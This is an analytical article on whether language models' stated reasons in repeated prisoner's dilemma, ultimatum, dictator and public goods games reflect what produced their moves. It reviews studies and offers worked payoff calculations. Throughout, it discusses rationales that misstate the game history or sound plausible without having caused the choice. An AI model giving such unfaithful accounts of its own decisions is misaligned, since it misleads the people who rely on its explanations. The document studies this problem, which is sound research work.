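# Do a Language Model's Stated Reasons Reflect How It Chose? Evidence from Repeated Economic Games

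## The games, and three kinds of stated reason

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. Since the early 2020s, researchers have had them play the games that economists use to study cooperation, such as the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. These games have fixed rules and payoffs in points, so researchers can work out what a purely self-interested player would do. Unlike the hand-written programs in earlier tournaments, language models can also give a reason for every move, often citing trust, fairness or the other player's likely strategy. Researchers disagree about whether those reasons describe what produced the moves.

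Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, give an example from a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 25% chance of ending after every round. One of Google's Gemini models played against a simple program called Generous Tit-for-Tat. In the fourth round Gemini defected, meaning it took the selfish option. Just before the move it wrote that the opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, that with a 25% chance of the game ending it should "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term", and that the opponent seemed likely to defect as well.

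Generous Tit-for-Tat opens by cooperating and defects only in reply to a defection. If Gemini's count was right, the opponent cooperated in round 1 and defected in rounds 2 and 3. In that case, Gemini must have provoked both defections by defecting in rounds 1 and 2, which its rationale doesn't mention.

Anyone with the log of the match can check the count of defections in Gemini's explanation and, with some arithmetic, whether defecting was a good way to score points. It is much harder to find out whether the 25% and the opponent's record led Gemini to defect. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 rationales of this sort and concluded that the reasoning in them is instrumental to the models' decisions, a causal claim that a log of moves alone cannot settle.

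### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Both Payne and Alloui-Cros and Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, use the standard payoffs (the model's points come first in each cell):

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
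| Model defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the 5 the temptation payoff (T), the 3 the reward (R), the 1 the punishment (P) and the 0 the sucker's payoff (S). Defecting earns a player more whatever the opponent does, 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. But if both players defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

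In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, say 100 tokens, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about tokens would accept even 1, so a self-interested proposer would offer 1. People typically offer 40 to 50, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

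The dictator game removes the responder's power to reject the offer. A self-interested proposer would therefore keep everything, but people typically give 20 to 30 tokens. Comparing the two games helps test a stated reason. A proposer who offers half in the ultimatum game "because it is fair" may simply fear rejection, which cannot happen in the dictator game.

In the trust game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes it, the first player passes some of an initial stake to the second, who receives triple that amount. The second player then returns as much or as little as she likes. If the first player expects her to keep it all, he should pass nothing.

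The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player decides how much to put into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it out equally. With four players and a multiplier of two, each token contributed returns half a token to every player, so the contributor loses half a token while the group as a whole gains one. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) has language models play this game and sorts their justifications into categories such as payoff maximisation, moral considerations and social norms.

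### What repetition adds

In a single prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player has only one reason to give for its choice. In a repeated game, it can also reason about what happened in earlier rounds, how a defection might be punished in the next round, and its record of cooperation, which may be valuable because the other player can see it. How valuable that record is depends on the horizon, meaning how long the game is likely to go on.

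When both players know exactly which round is the last, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. Nobody can be punished after the last round, so both defect in it. Cooperating in the round before then earns no later reward, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in long games of fixed length, people behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. Experimenters who want to avoid the problem end the game at random, with a fixed chance after each round, called the continuation probability, that there will be another.

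Four simple strategies serve as opponents and as points of comparison:

- Always cooperate and always defect do what their names suggest, whatever the other player does.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game.

The Generous Tit-for-Tat that Gemini faced is tit-for-tat with a 10% chance of letting a defection pass.

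As long as nobody has defected, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperate produce the same record of moves. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, a model's statement that its opponent is playing tit-for-tat is therefore a guess, however confident the wording. The guess matters because defecting in every round is the best reply to always cooperate, but against grim trigger it can earn much less than cooperating would.

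How costly depends on the continuation probability. Call it δ, and suppose the opponent plays grim trigger. A player who cooperates throughout earns R in every round, for an expected total of R + δR + δ²R + …, which comes to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once. After that the opponent defects forever, the best answer to which is to defect as well, and every later round brings P. The expected total is T + δP/(1 − δ). So cooperating is at least as good when

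R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) derive the same threshold in the form g/(1 + g), where g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, divided by R − P. Here g is 1.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments with termination probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75%. The expected totals against grim trigger are then as follows.

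| Chance of ending after each round | Continuation probability | Points from cooperating throughout | Points from defecting throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 |

At 10% and 25%, then, cooperation is the best reply to grim trigger, and at 75% it is not.

This threshold shows when cooperation can be worthwhile against an opponent who plays grim trigger. It does not depend on the sucker's payoff, which matters to a player who is unsure what the opponent will do. If that player thinks the opponent is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, the required continuation probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6. People also don't reliably cooperate when the threshold is met. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers on human players and looked at each person's opening move in their seventh repeated game. The cooperation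 rate was 49% in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% in games where it could not.

The models in the tournaments differed even more. At a termination probability of 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, given the same prompt, in 95.7%. (Newer models have since replaced both.) The threshold therefore cannot be used to predict what a given player will do, let alone why. But it can be used to judge a player's arguments. For example, "The game will probably end now, so I defect" is sound at 75% and rather weak at 25%.

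Suppose that Gemini had also defected in round 3. If it cooperates from round 4 on, Generous Tit-for-Tat has a 10% chance of forgiving it immediately, which is worth 0.3 points on average, and then cooperates in every later round. With three more rounds expected after round 4, Gemini can expect 9.3 points in total. If it keeps defecting, it can expect 1.4 points a round over four rounds, or 5.6. Short-term thinking would therefore lose it 3.7 points on average against its actual opponent. But Gemini did not know which strategy it was playing against, and the record would have fit grim trigger equally well, in which case returning to cooperation would not have helped. Given that uncertainty, Gemini was overconfident in using the phrase "best strategy".

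### How a model makes its move

A language model keeps no memory of the match between rounds, so before each round the experimenter's software builds a prompt from the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far. It then adds the model's answer to the history for the next prompt. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) used this method for ten-round games in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, and called the two options F and J so that loaded words like "cooperate" would not steer the choice. Payne and Alloui-Cros added the termination probability to the prompt, told the model to maximise its total score, and asked for reasoning followed by a single letter, C or D.

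In the experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, the prompt gives a 70% chance of another round and shows only the last ten rounds, but every game runs for thirty. A model that reasons from the 70% is reasoning correctly from the information it has, even though that figure is false.

The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text. The move in the game is one of these picks. Akata and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects the pick, to zero, so the software takes the most probable token. Payne and Alloui-Cros set it to 0.7 for GPT-4o mini, so the same prompt can lead to cooperation on one run and defection on the next. If the model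 writes a rationale first, chance enters earlier, because a different opening sentence may lead to a different move.

This makes "why did the model defect?" a slightly misleading question, because the causes worth finding are the ones that set the probability of defecting. A single move is weak evidence of whether that probability was 55% or 99%, and the same confident explanation would fit both.

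### Three kinds of stated reason

A stated reason is any explanation a model writes for a choice it is making or has made. These explanations differ in when the model writes them.

A reasoning trace is the long text that a reasoning model, which is trained to think in writing, produces before its answer. In a repeated game, it may run to dozens of sentences, including a round-by-round history, guesses about the opponent and frequent changes of mind. A rationale is a short justification that the model is prompted to give with its move, usually just before it. Gemini's paragraph in the fourth round is an example. An after-the-fact explanation is the model's response to a question that the experimenter asks after the move. The model writes it by continuing a text that already contains the move.

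The order matters because each token depends only on the text before it, so a reasoning trace or a rationale can influence the move that follows. An after-the-fact explanation may well affect the next move if the experimenter leaves it in the history, but it cannot have influenced the move it explains. If a prompt asks for the letter first and the justification second, the "rationale" is an after-the-fact explanation.

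The text a model writes before its move can strongly affect which move it chooses. Tirapongprasert and colleagues interrupted the reasoning traces of a mid-sized open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, after each sentence and measured the probabilities of the two moves. Against an opponent that always cooperates, where defecting scores highest, the average probability of defecting was 0.27 before any reasoning and 0.83 after the full trace. The trace affected the choice, but this doesn't show that each sentence mattered, or that the trace had its effect through what it appears to mean.

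Models can also play these games without writing any reasons. Akata and colleagues limited GPT-4's answers to a single token, and after an opponent defected once, GPT-4 still consistently refused to cooperate again, even though the opponent cooperated in every later round. So when a similar model writes a paragraph about retaliation before retaliating, the paragraph may not have affected its choice.

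### Faithful and plausible

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process. In a game, a stated reason is faithful if it names the factors that produced the choice, and plausible if it sounds convincing to a reader. A reason can have either quality without the other. For example, "I chose F because it was listed first" may be an accurate explanation for betraying a partner, even though most people would find it silly.

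Readers can't easily notice the difference. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training makes language models' explanations of themselves plausible by default, and that most evaluations of these explanations check little besides plausibility. If so, how sensible Gemini's paragraph sounds is hardly evidence that it is true, because it would sound about as sensible if it were false.

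Faithfulness is also separate from timing. An explanation written after the move can be faithful if the model has some way to identify the factors that influenced its choice, and a rationale written before the move can name the wrong factors.

A stated reason can go wrong in three ways, and each calls for a different check.

A stated reason may be false about the game, as when the model gives the wrong number of defections by the opponent, the wrong payoff or the wrong first defector. Comparing the stated reason with the prompt reveals these errors. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that some researchers use "faithfulness" to mean this kind of agreement with the input, and that others confuse it with faithfulness to the model's own decision process. If a model bases its choice on a miscount and gives that count as its reason,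 the reason is faithful to how it chose, even though it is false about the game.

A stated reason may not fit the move. In the tournament with a 75% termination probability, an OpenAI model wrote that the game would probably end after any given round, and that it would keep cooperating because this "could foster trust". Payne and Alloui-Cros call that last step almost a non sequitur, and they are right, because a player has less reason to care about trust when the game is likely to end. A more obvious mismatch would be an argument for cooperating followed by a defection. To find either kind, a reader needs only the text, the move and some judgement about what counts as a good argument.

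A stated reason may also fit the move perfectly without having produced it. Comparing the text with the log can't reveal this, because everything matches. A counterfactual test changes one feature of the situation and checks whether the choice and the stated reason change with it. If the 25% termination probability affected Gemini's choice, a different probability should have altered its chance of defecting. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash did cooperate less as the probability rose, in 85.2% of its moves at 10%, 76.8% at 25% and 2.2% at 75%. But these averages cover many opponents and come from one tournament per condition. A model could respond to the termination probability in general while some other feature, such as two defections in the recent history, decided its move in the fourth round of match 170. Testing this would require submitting that round's prompt many times with only the 25%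 altered, and then again with only the history altered. Even this evidence would be indirect. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out, nobody can observe the decision process itself, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and results can vary with the task and the model.

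## What models write when they give reasons for a move

The simplest way to study stated reasons is to collect many of them and count what they mention. Social scientists call this content coding. The researcher draws up categories, such as "refers to how long the game will last", and a coder decides which of them fit each text. Coders used to be research assistants, but the coder for language models' rationales is usually another language model, because people would take too long to read 30,000 paragraphs about the prisoner's dilemma.

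### Counting mentions of the horizon and the opponent

Payne and Alloui-Cros collected their rationales in seven tournaments, each with 20 or 24 players who met one another in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each phase, strategies that scored well gained copies and strategies that scored badly lost them. The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined them for the last tournament. The models cooperated at these rates:

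| Tournament | Chance of ending after each round | Gemini | OpenAI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | – |
| Older models | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | – |
| Newer models | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | – |
| Newer models | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | – |
| Newer models | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | – |
| Newer models, with mutation | 10% | 84.4% | 87.3% | – |
| Three models together | 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

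"Mutation" means that the experimenters put a player that moves at random back into the population in every phase.

Payne and Alloui-Cros had two models, a Gemini model and Claude 3 Haiku, code a random 10% of the 31,949 rationales. Claude 3 Haiku had written some of the rationales it coded. The models coded whether each rationale referred to the horizon explicitly, implicitly or not at all, and whether it contained a hypothesis about what type of player the opponent was.

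Gemini and Claude agreed on 84.0% of the horizon codes and 86.6% of the opponent codes. Some of that agreement is due to chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement). On the opponent question, Gemini answered yes for 73.0% of the rationales and Claude for 85.5%. Two coders answering at random at those rates would agree 66.3% of the time. The observed 86.6% is 60% of the way from 66.3% to full agreement, so kappa is 0.60. For the horizon question, kappa is 0.75. Both values measure agreement between the two models, not with a human reader.

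Gemini and Claude disagreed in a consistent way about whether a rationale modelled the opponent. Gemini counted a rationale only if it put a label on the opponent, as in "they seem to be a TitForTat player". Claude also counted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's moves, such as "since they have cooperated, I will...". Both readings of the instruction are defensible, but they measure different things. By Claude's standard, even a one-line tit-for-tat program would count as modelling its opponent if it stated its rule in writing.

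It is unclear how often the models mention the horizon, because the paper's tables give different figures and the paper does not explain the difference. In one table, Gemini mentions it in 94.9% of its rationales and OpenAI's models in 76.4%. The counts in the tables that split the rationales by termination probability give 70.0% and 57.5%. Gemini mentions the horizon more often in both cases.

### Does the mention make a difference?

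Payne and Alloui-Cros believe that the model arrives at its decision by writing the rationale. They call the reasoning "instrumental", as opposed to a "spandrel", an evolutionary by-product with no function. They argue, in part, that the rationale constrains the move because it comes first, but this order only makes an influence possible.

To show that there was one, they turn to correlations. If writing about the horizon changes what Gemini does, its cooperation rate should differ between rationales that mention the horizon and rationales that don't. These are the rates in the coded sample, with the number of rationales in brackets:

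| Chance of ending | Gemini mentions the horizon | Gemini doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.2% (696) | 85.3% (381) |
| 25% | 62.5% (120) | 81.6% (98) |
| 75% | 0.7% (146) | 0% (2) |
| 10%, with mutation | 93.4% (213) | 13.6% (22) |

The gap in the top row is so small that chance could easily produce it. At 75%, only two rationales lacked a mention, which is too few for a comparison.

The best evidence for the "instrumental" view comes from raising the chance of the game ending from 10% to 25%. Gemini's cooperation then fell by about 25 points when its rationale mentioned the horizon and by less than 4 when it didn't. We would expect this if the chance of ending affected the move through the rationale.

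The gap in cooperation between rationales that mention the horizon and those that don't could also come from pooling two Gemini models. The 25% row contains 218 Gemini rationales, more than a one-in-ten sample of either 25% tournament would yield across all its models, so it must combine the two tournaments, each with a different Gemini. The older Gemini cooperated 47.3% of the time and the newer one 76.8%. Suppose that mentioning the horizon made no difference to either model, but that the older one wrote half of the rationales with a mention and almost none of the others. Cooperation would then be about 62% with a mention and 77% without, close to the figures in the table. We can't tell from the published percentages whether this happened.

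The mutation row is stranger because the chance of ending is 10% again, yet the gap is 80 points instead of 2. The history of the match probably explains much of this gap. In this tournament, Gemini cooperated 99.1% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation and 6.5% of the time after mutual defection. It is likely to write about long-term gains after a run of cooperation and about an untrustworthy opponent after a run of defections. Mentions of the horizon would then be correlated with cooperation even if deleting them had no effect on the moves. The correlation can't show whether the history changed the move through the stated reason or changed each separately.

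The definition of opponent modelling makes one result hard to interpret. When an opponent had just defected, OpenAI's models retaliated in 76.2% of the cases where the rationale was coded as modelling the opponent and in none of the cases where it wasn't. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this compelling evidence that modelling minds matters to the models' strategy. But by the looser standard, even "they defected, so I will defect" counts as modelling. The zero is therefore largely a product of the coding, since a retaliation that the model explains as retaliation would almost always be coded as modelling.

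A machine for making up justifications would need to change its style predictably, because a defection calls for a different excuse from a cooperative move, and a machine that reads the history before making up its excuse will refer to the history. Their further argument that such a machine "wouldn't need to change its justification style so predictably" is therefore wrong.

Their argument from mistakes is more persuasive than the correlations. In the 75% tournament, Gemini cooperated in only one of the 146 coded rationales that mentioned the horizon. In that one, it put the expected length of the match at 4 rounds, which would be right for a 25% chance of ending. At 75%, the expected length is 1/0.75, or 1.33 rounds. From this error, Gemini reasoned that it was worth building trust because there were several rounds to come. Payne and Alloui-Cros infer that it would probably have defected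 if it had done the calculation correctly. The unusual move came with a mistaken belief, which appeared first in the text. But this is one case, and they found it by looking at the exception. We would also need to know how often Gemini made the same mistake and defected anyway.

Their other example is weaker. One of OpenAI's models cooperated in the fifth round against the random player after writing that both sides had "consistently cooperated", although the opponent had defected in the round before. Payne and Alloui-Cros think that a model that decided from the real moves and then invented a rationale would more likely have defected. They may be right, but in the 25% tournament with newer models, OpenAI's model cooperated 18.5% of the time after rounds in which only it had cooperated, so such a move needs no special explanation. A model that was already likely to cooperate might also have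 written a history to match that choice.

### The same consideration, opposite moves

A code records that a rationale mentions a consideration, but not whether the model treats it as a reason to cooperate or to defect. In the 75% tournament, OpenAI's model cited the 75% chance of the game ending and kept cooperating to build trust, while Gemini cited the same chance and defected. Both rationales get the same code because both explicitly mention the horizon.

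The paper introduces this OpenAI rationale as a case where the model reflects on the horizon "before deciding to defect", but the model wrote "I will continue to cooperate". This is probably a slip, since the next paragraph treats the move as cooperative. The mistake is easy to make because readers expect defection when the game has a 75% chance of ending.

Within one tournament, Claude mentioned the horizon in every coded rationale but used it to justify both defection and cooperation. In one match against the random player, with a 10% chance of ending, it wrote of the "high probability of the game ending" and defected. In another match with the same opponent and the same chance, it wrote that 10% left room for a longer relationship, and it cooperated. Because every coded rationale mentions the horizon, the mention cannot explain why Claude defected on some moves and not others.

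A rationale can also include a consideration that makes no difference to its conclusion. Gemini once wrote that its opponent was alternating between cooperation and defection, predicted a defection next, and chose to defect. It then added that defecting would be the best choice even if the prediction was wrong, so by its own argument the prediction made no difference. Payne and Alloui-Cros present this as "a terrific illustration of reasoning in action". It is a good illustration of pattern recognition, but the pattern may have had nothing to do with the move.

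### Reasons for contributing and for free-riding

Finer categories of reasons help a little. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, they choose between a group whose members can reward and punish each other and a group whose members can't. Each copy then gets 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute, and the experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6. GPT-4o sorted the copies' stated reasons into 15 categories, giving each one as many categories as applied.

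Four models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B) make up the paper's "increasingly cooperative" group. The "increasingly defecting" group consists of o1-mini alone, an OpenAI reasoning model that contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69.3% of the time. Their rationales for how much to contribute contained the following:

| Type of reason | Cooperative models | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fostering cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
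| Any economic reasoning | 86.4% | 92.0% |
| Nash equilibrium or rational self-interest | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| Free-riding | 0.1% | 28.3% |
| Reputation | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Moral considerations | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The paper also gives figures for payoff maximisation (84.5% for the cooperative models, 50.7% for o1-mini) and social norms (21.3% and 25.9%). However, the two o1-mini figures look like pooled values, because they have no confidence intervals and are repeated in the columns for other groups of models. In the o1-mini column, risk management as a whole is 6.3% and one of its sub-categories is 26.8%, which is impossible if both describe the same rationales.

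As with the horizon, the same label covers arguments for contributing and arguments against it. The models that contributed the most cited their own payoff in most of their rationales. Llama, for example, wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, each token contributed returns 1.6/7, or 0.23 tokens, to the contributor, so contributing 20 leaves Llama more than 15 tokens worse off unless the others reward it afterwards. o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff, which is correct within the round.

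The reasons also vary with the kind of decision. Moral considerations appear in 1.0% of the cooperative models' rationales for contributing, but in 35.2% of their rationales for rewarding and punishing others. A researcher who coded only the rationales for contributing would have concluded that these models almost never give moral reasons.

Two features of the design make the counts harder to interpret. The prompt showed each model the reasons it had given in the previous five rounds, so a model that once wrote about setting a good example would read that sentence again before its next move. Some of the consistency in its reasons may be copying, and a reason that had no effect on the move it was given for could affect later ones. Also, o1-mini works through the problem in a hidden reasoning trace before it answers, and GPT-4o coded only the short rationale in the answer.

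In one of the paper's robustness checks, the researchers rewrote the game as a community project and asked for the contribution before the reason, so the rationale explained a choice already made. In a single run, Llama contributed 18.8 tokens on average, compared with 18.7 in the original version. Apparently it didn't have to write about cooperation first to cooperate. For o1-mini, the share of free-riding fell from 69.3% to 45.7%, but the wording and the order changed together, so either could have caused the drop.

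### Generous offers and the fear of rejection

Rationales can also surprise readers. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play a one-shot ultimatum game for stakes between $10 and $10,000 and give a rationale before each offer. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% of the money on average, while a small Llama model offered 67.9%, far more than people usually do.

The models mostly justified such seemingly kind offers by the danger of rejection. Mistral 7B, advising a human with $10 to divide, recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9 to "maximize the likelihood of having a non-zero distribution". The models mentioned fairness mainly as a way to get the offer accepted, and many still used the language of fairness when a change in the stake or the opponent moved them away from an equal split. In the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig call the models' reasoning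 "puzzling to a human observer" and conclude that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

This caution is puzzling because the offers are much higher than they need to be. The researchers also asked the models what share they would accept as responders. Llama 3.3 70B's minimum averaged 10%, and Mistral's averaged 47%. Yet with $10 at stake and another AI as the responder, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% when playing for itself. By its own standards, half would have been safe. Fear of rejection can explain why a model offers more than 1%, but not why it offers so much.

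Araujo and Uhlig warn that rationales "do not reliably certify" that an offer came from coherent optimisation, which is hard to reconcile with "actually reflect". They also found errors in the rationales, such as appeals to tit-for-tat in a one-round game. Another supposed error, the claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium, is partly right. If the responder will reject any offer below 90%, offering 90% is the proposer's best reply. But a self-interested responder would have no reason to carry out that threat.

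The dictator game provides a rough check. Recipients can't reject an offer, so the very generous offers should disappear if fear of rejection explains them. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) had eight models play a one-shot version. Most tended towards an even split, and the Grok, Gemini and Llama models frequently gave away more than half. Most of the eight models were not in the ultimatum study, so the comparison is loose. Still, models can evidently be this generous when rejection is impossible.

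Einwiller and colleagues also counted words in the answers like "because" and "therefore", which introduce justifications, and expressions like "I think" and "potentially", which signal how committed the writer is. DeepSeek used more justifying words, and a greater variety of them, when it split the money evenly than when it favoured one side. The researchers take this as a sign of "deeper reasoning". The counts show only that DeepSeek writes more justification for even splits, since a "because" is counted whether it introduces the real reason or an irrelevant one.

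In the same experiments, Gemini was far more generous when the prompt used "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin" as the name of the currency. A count of Gemini's stated reasons would miss this influence unless Gemini wrote that the abbreviation had made it more generous.

### Reasons that change with the round

Content coding is most useful for showing when a model mentions a consideration. In an early example, *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) had GPT-4 play five-round games and explain its reasoning before each choice. GPT-4 also coded the explanations, and Guo checked a random subset by hand.

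In the ultimatum game, with $100 to divide in each round, responders rejected offers most often in the third round. They cited the hope of better offers later in all 72 of those rejections. Among responders who accepted $30 or less, about two-thirds wrote in the first two rounds that they expected better offers to come. In the last two rounds, only about 10% did, and around 80% pointed out that few rounds were left. So GPT-4 wrote about future offers mainly when it could still influence them. This is a finding about its rationales, regardless of what produced its choices.

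In the prisoner's dilemma, over 95% of the rationales for cooperating in the first four rounds mentioned reputation, the idea that cooperating now might encourage the other player to cooperate later. Fewer than 20% showed signs of altruism. If reputation was the main motive, cooperation should have collapsed in the fifth and last round, but it did not among players whose prompt listed "fairness concern" as a trait. When two of these players met, both cooperated in 98.8% of all rounds, so at least 94 of the 100 pairs must have cooperated in the last round. Guo attributes this partly to errors of judgement, such as the apparent belief that defecting could provoke the other player to defect in the same round.

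Other players had "selfishness" in their prompt in place of "fairness concern". Pairs of selfish players cooperated in 9.1% of their moves and pairs of fair players in 99.4%, so one phrase in the prompt accounted for nearly all of the difference, while the rationales for cooperating were mostly about reputation. This doesn't prove the rationales wrong. Guo coded them for reputation and altruism but not for fairness, and since every prompt also listed "strategic thinking" and "payoff maximization" as traits, GPT-4 may have been repeating its instructions. The coding shows that GPT-4 talked about reputation in nearly every case where it cooperated before the last round, but Guo had to change the prompt to find out what the cooperation depended on.

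## What the choices alone show about fairness and strategy

Even without stated reasons, researchers can change the situation, as Guo did with the prompt, and work out which motives fit a model's moves, because different motives then lead to different choices. For example, a model that cooperates so that its partner will cooperate later should defect when no rounds remain after the current one, whereas a model that cooperates because it dislikes coming out ahead should keep cooperating. If the same model has also stated a reason, researchers can check it against the result.

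### Four numbers that describe a strategy

A strategy is a complete plan, with a move for every history that could come up. Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma can go in more than a million ways, so most researchers look only at the previous round, which has four possible outcomes. P(C|CD) is the probability that a player cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected (the player's own move always comes first). P(C|CC), P(C|DC) and P(C|DD) work the same way. Together they are the player's conditional cooperation probabilities, and the well-known strategies have simple values:

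| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. Forgiver answers a defection with one defection and then cooperates again. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only after DC, a round in which the player defected and the opponent cooperated.

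Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, measured these probabilities directly. Instead of waiting for a match to produce each outcome, they wrote it into the prompt as the previous round. They then asked for a single character, L (cooperate) or R (defect), with no explanation, and repeated each prompt 50 times. The models cooperated this often out of 50:

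| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous Tit-for-Tat |

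Numbers like these can contradict a stated reason. For example, GPT-4o cooperated in none of the 150 trials that followed a round with a defection. If it wrote in this same setting that it was always willing to rebuild trust, that claim would not match its choices.

The choices can also show that a reason is a poor one. Suppose Claude said it retaliated to make exploitation unprofitable. An opponent who always defects against Forgiver alternates between earning 5 points and 1 point, an average of 3 per round, the same as it would earn by cooperating. Because the 5 comes first, always defecting gives a slightly higher expected total if the game could end after any round. The deterrent doesn't work, although Claude might still have retaliated for that reason.

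A result of 50 out of 50 is less certain than it looks. Pal and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model except GPT-5, and at that setting a model that gives L a 55% probability will answer L nearly every time. L was also the first option in every prompt, so a preference for the first option, or for the letter L, would look like cooperation.

The four numbers also leave out everything before the previous round. When Pal and colleagues added one more round to the prompt, Claude no longer always cooperated after mutual cooperation. It defected in all 50 trials if the other player had exploited it in the round before the mutual cooperation. GPT-5 never cooperated after CD in the one-round version, but in the two-round version it cooperated in 46 of 50 trials when it had exploited the other player first and then been exploited in return. A stated reason such as "I defected first,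 so this was fair" could fit those choices, and someone with only the one-round numbers would wrongly reject it.

Frequencies from ordinary matches are even harder to interpret. Payne and Alloui-Cros, for example, gave their models a record of up to 20 earlier rounds. Pal and colleagues point out that the cooperation rates after each outcome are therefore averages over many different histories.

### Working back from a record of play

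Often the matches are all a researcher has. For human players, economists then use strategy-frequency estimation, which goes back to work by Dal Bó and Fréchette in 2011. The researcher draws up a list of candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them, apart from occasional slips with probability ε. If a strategy would have made the same move as the player in m out of n rounds, the probability of the player's record under that strategy is

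(1 − ε)^m × ε^(n − m).

The researcher doesn't know which strategy each player follows, so the formula for each player averages these probabilities across all the strategies on the list, weighting each by the share of players who use it. A computer then searches for the shares and the slip rate that make the full set of records most probable.

In a hypothetical ten-round record, tit-for-tat matches nine moves and grim trigger matches six. With a slip rate of 10%, the record is (0.9/0.1)³, or 729, times as probable under tit-for-tat as under grim trigger.

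The method works reasonably well on people. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) elicited players' strategies directly and found that estimates from round-by-round choices matched them fairly well. Most players used always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

With language models, the repeated matches of one model take the place of the human subjects. The standard method assumes that every player slips at the same rate, but models run at different temperatures are unlikely to do so. Bland (2025) relaxes this assumption in *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method*. The method also assumes that its list of candidate strategies includes the one each player really uses. If a player's strategy isn't on the list, the method still counts the player as using one that is.

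A trained classifier has the same weakness. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, generated matches from four simple programs (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift), with errors in 0% or 5% of moves. They trained several kinds of machine-learning model to identify the program from its moves, then applied the best one to ten-round games between language models and excluded low-confidence classifications. The four programs did not include grim trigger, which GPT-4o played in the experiment by Pal and colleagues. The classifier can only mislabel such a player or classify it with low confidence.

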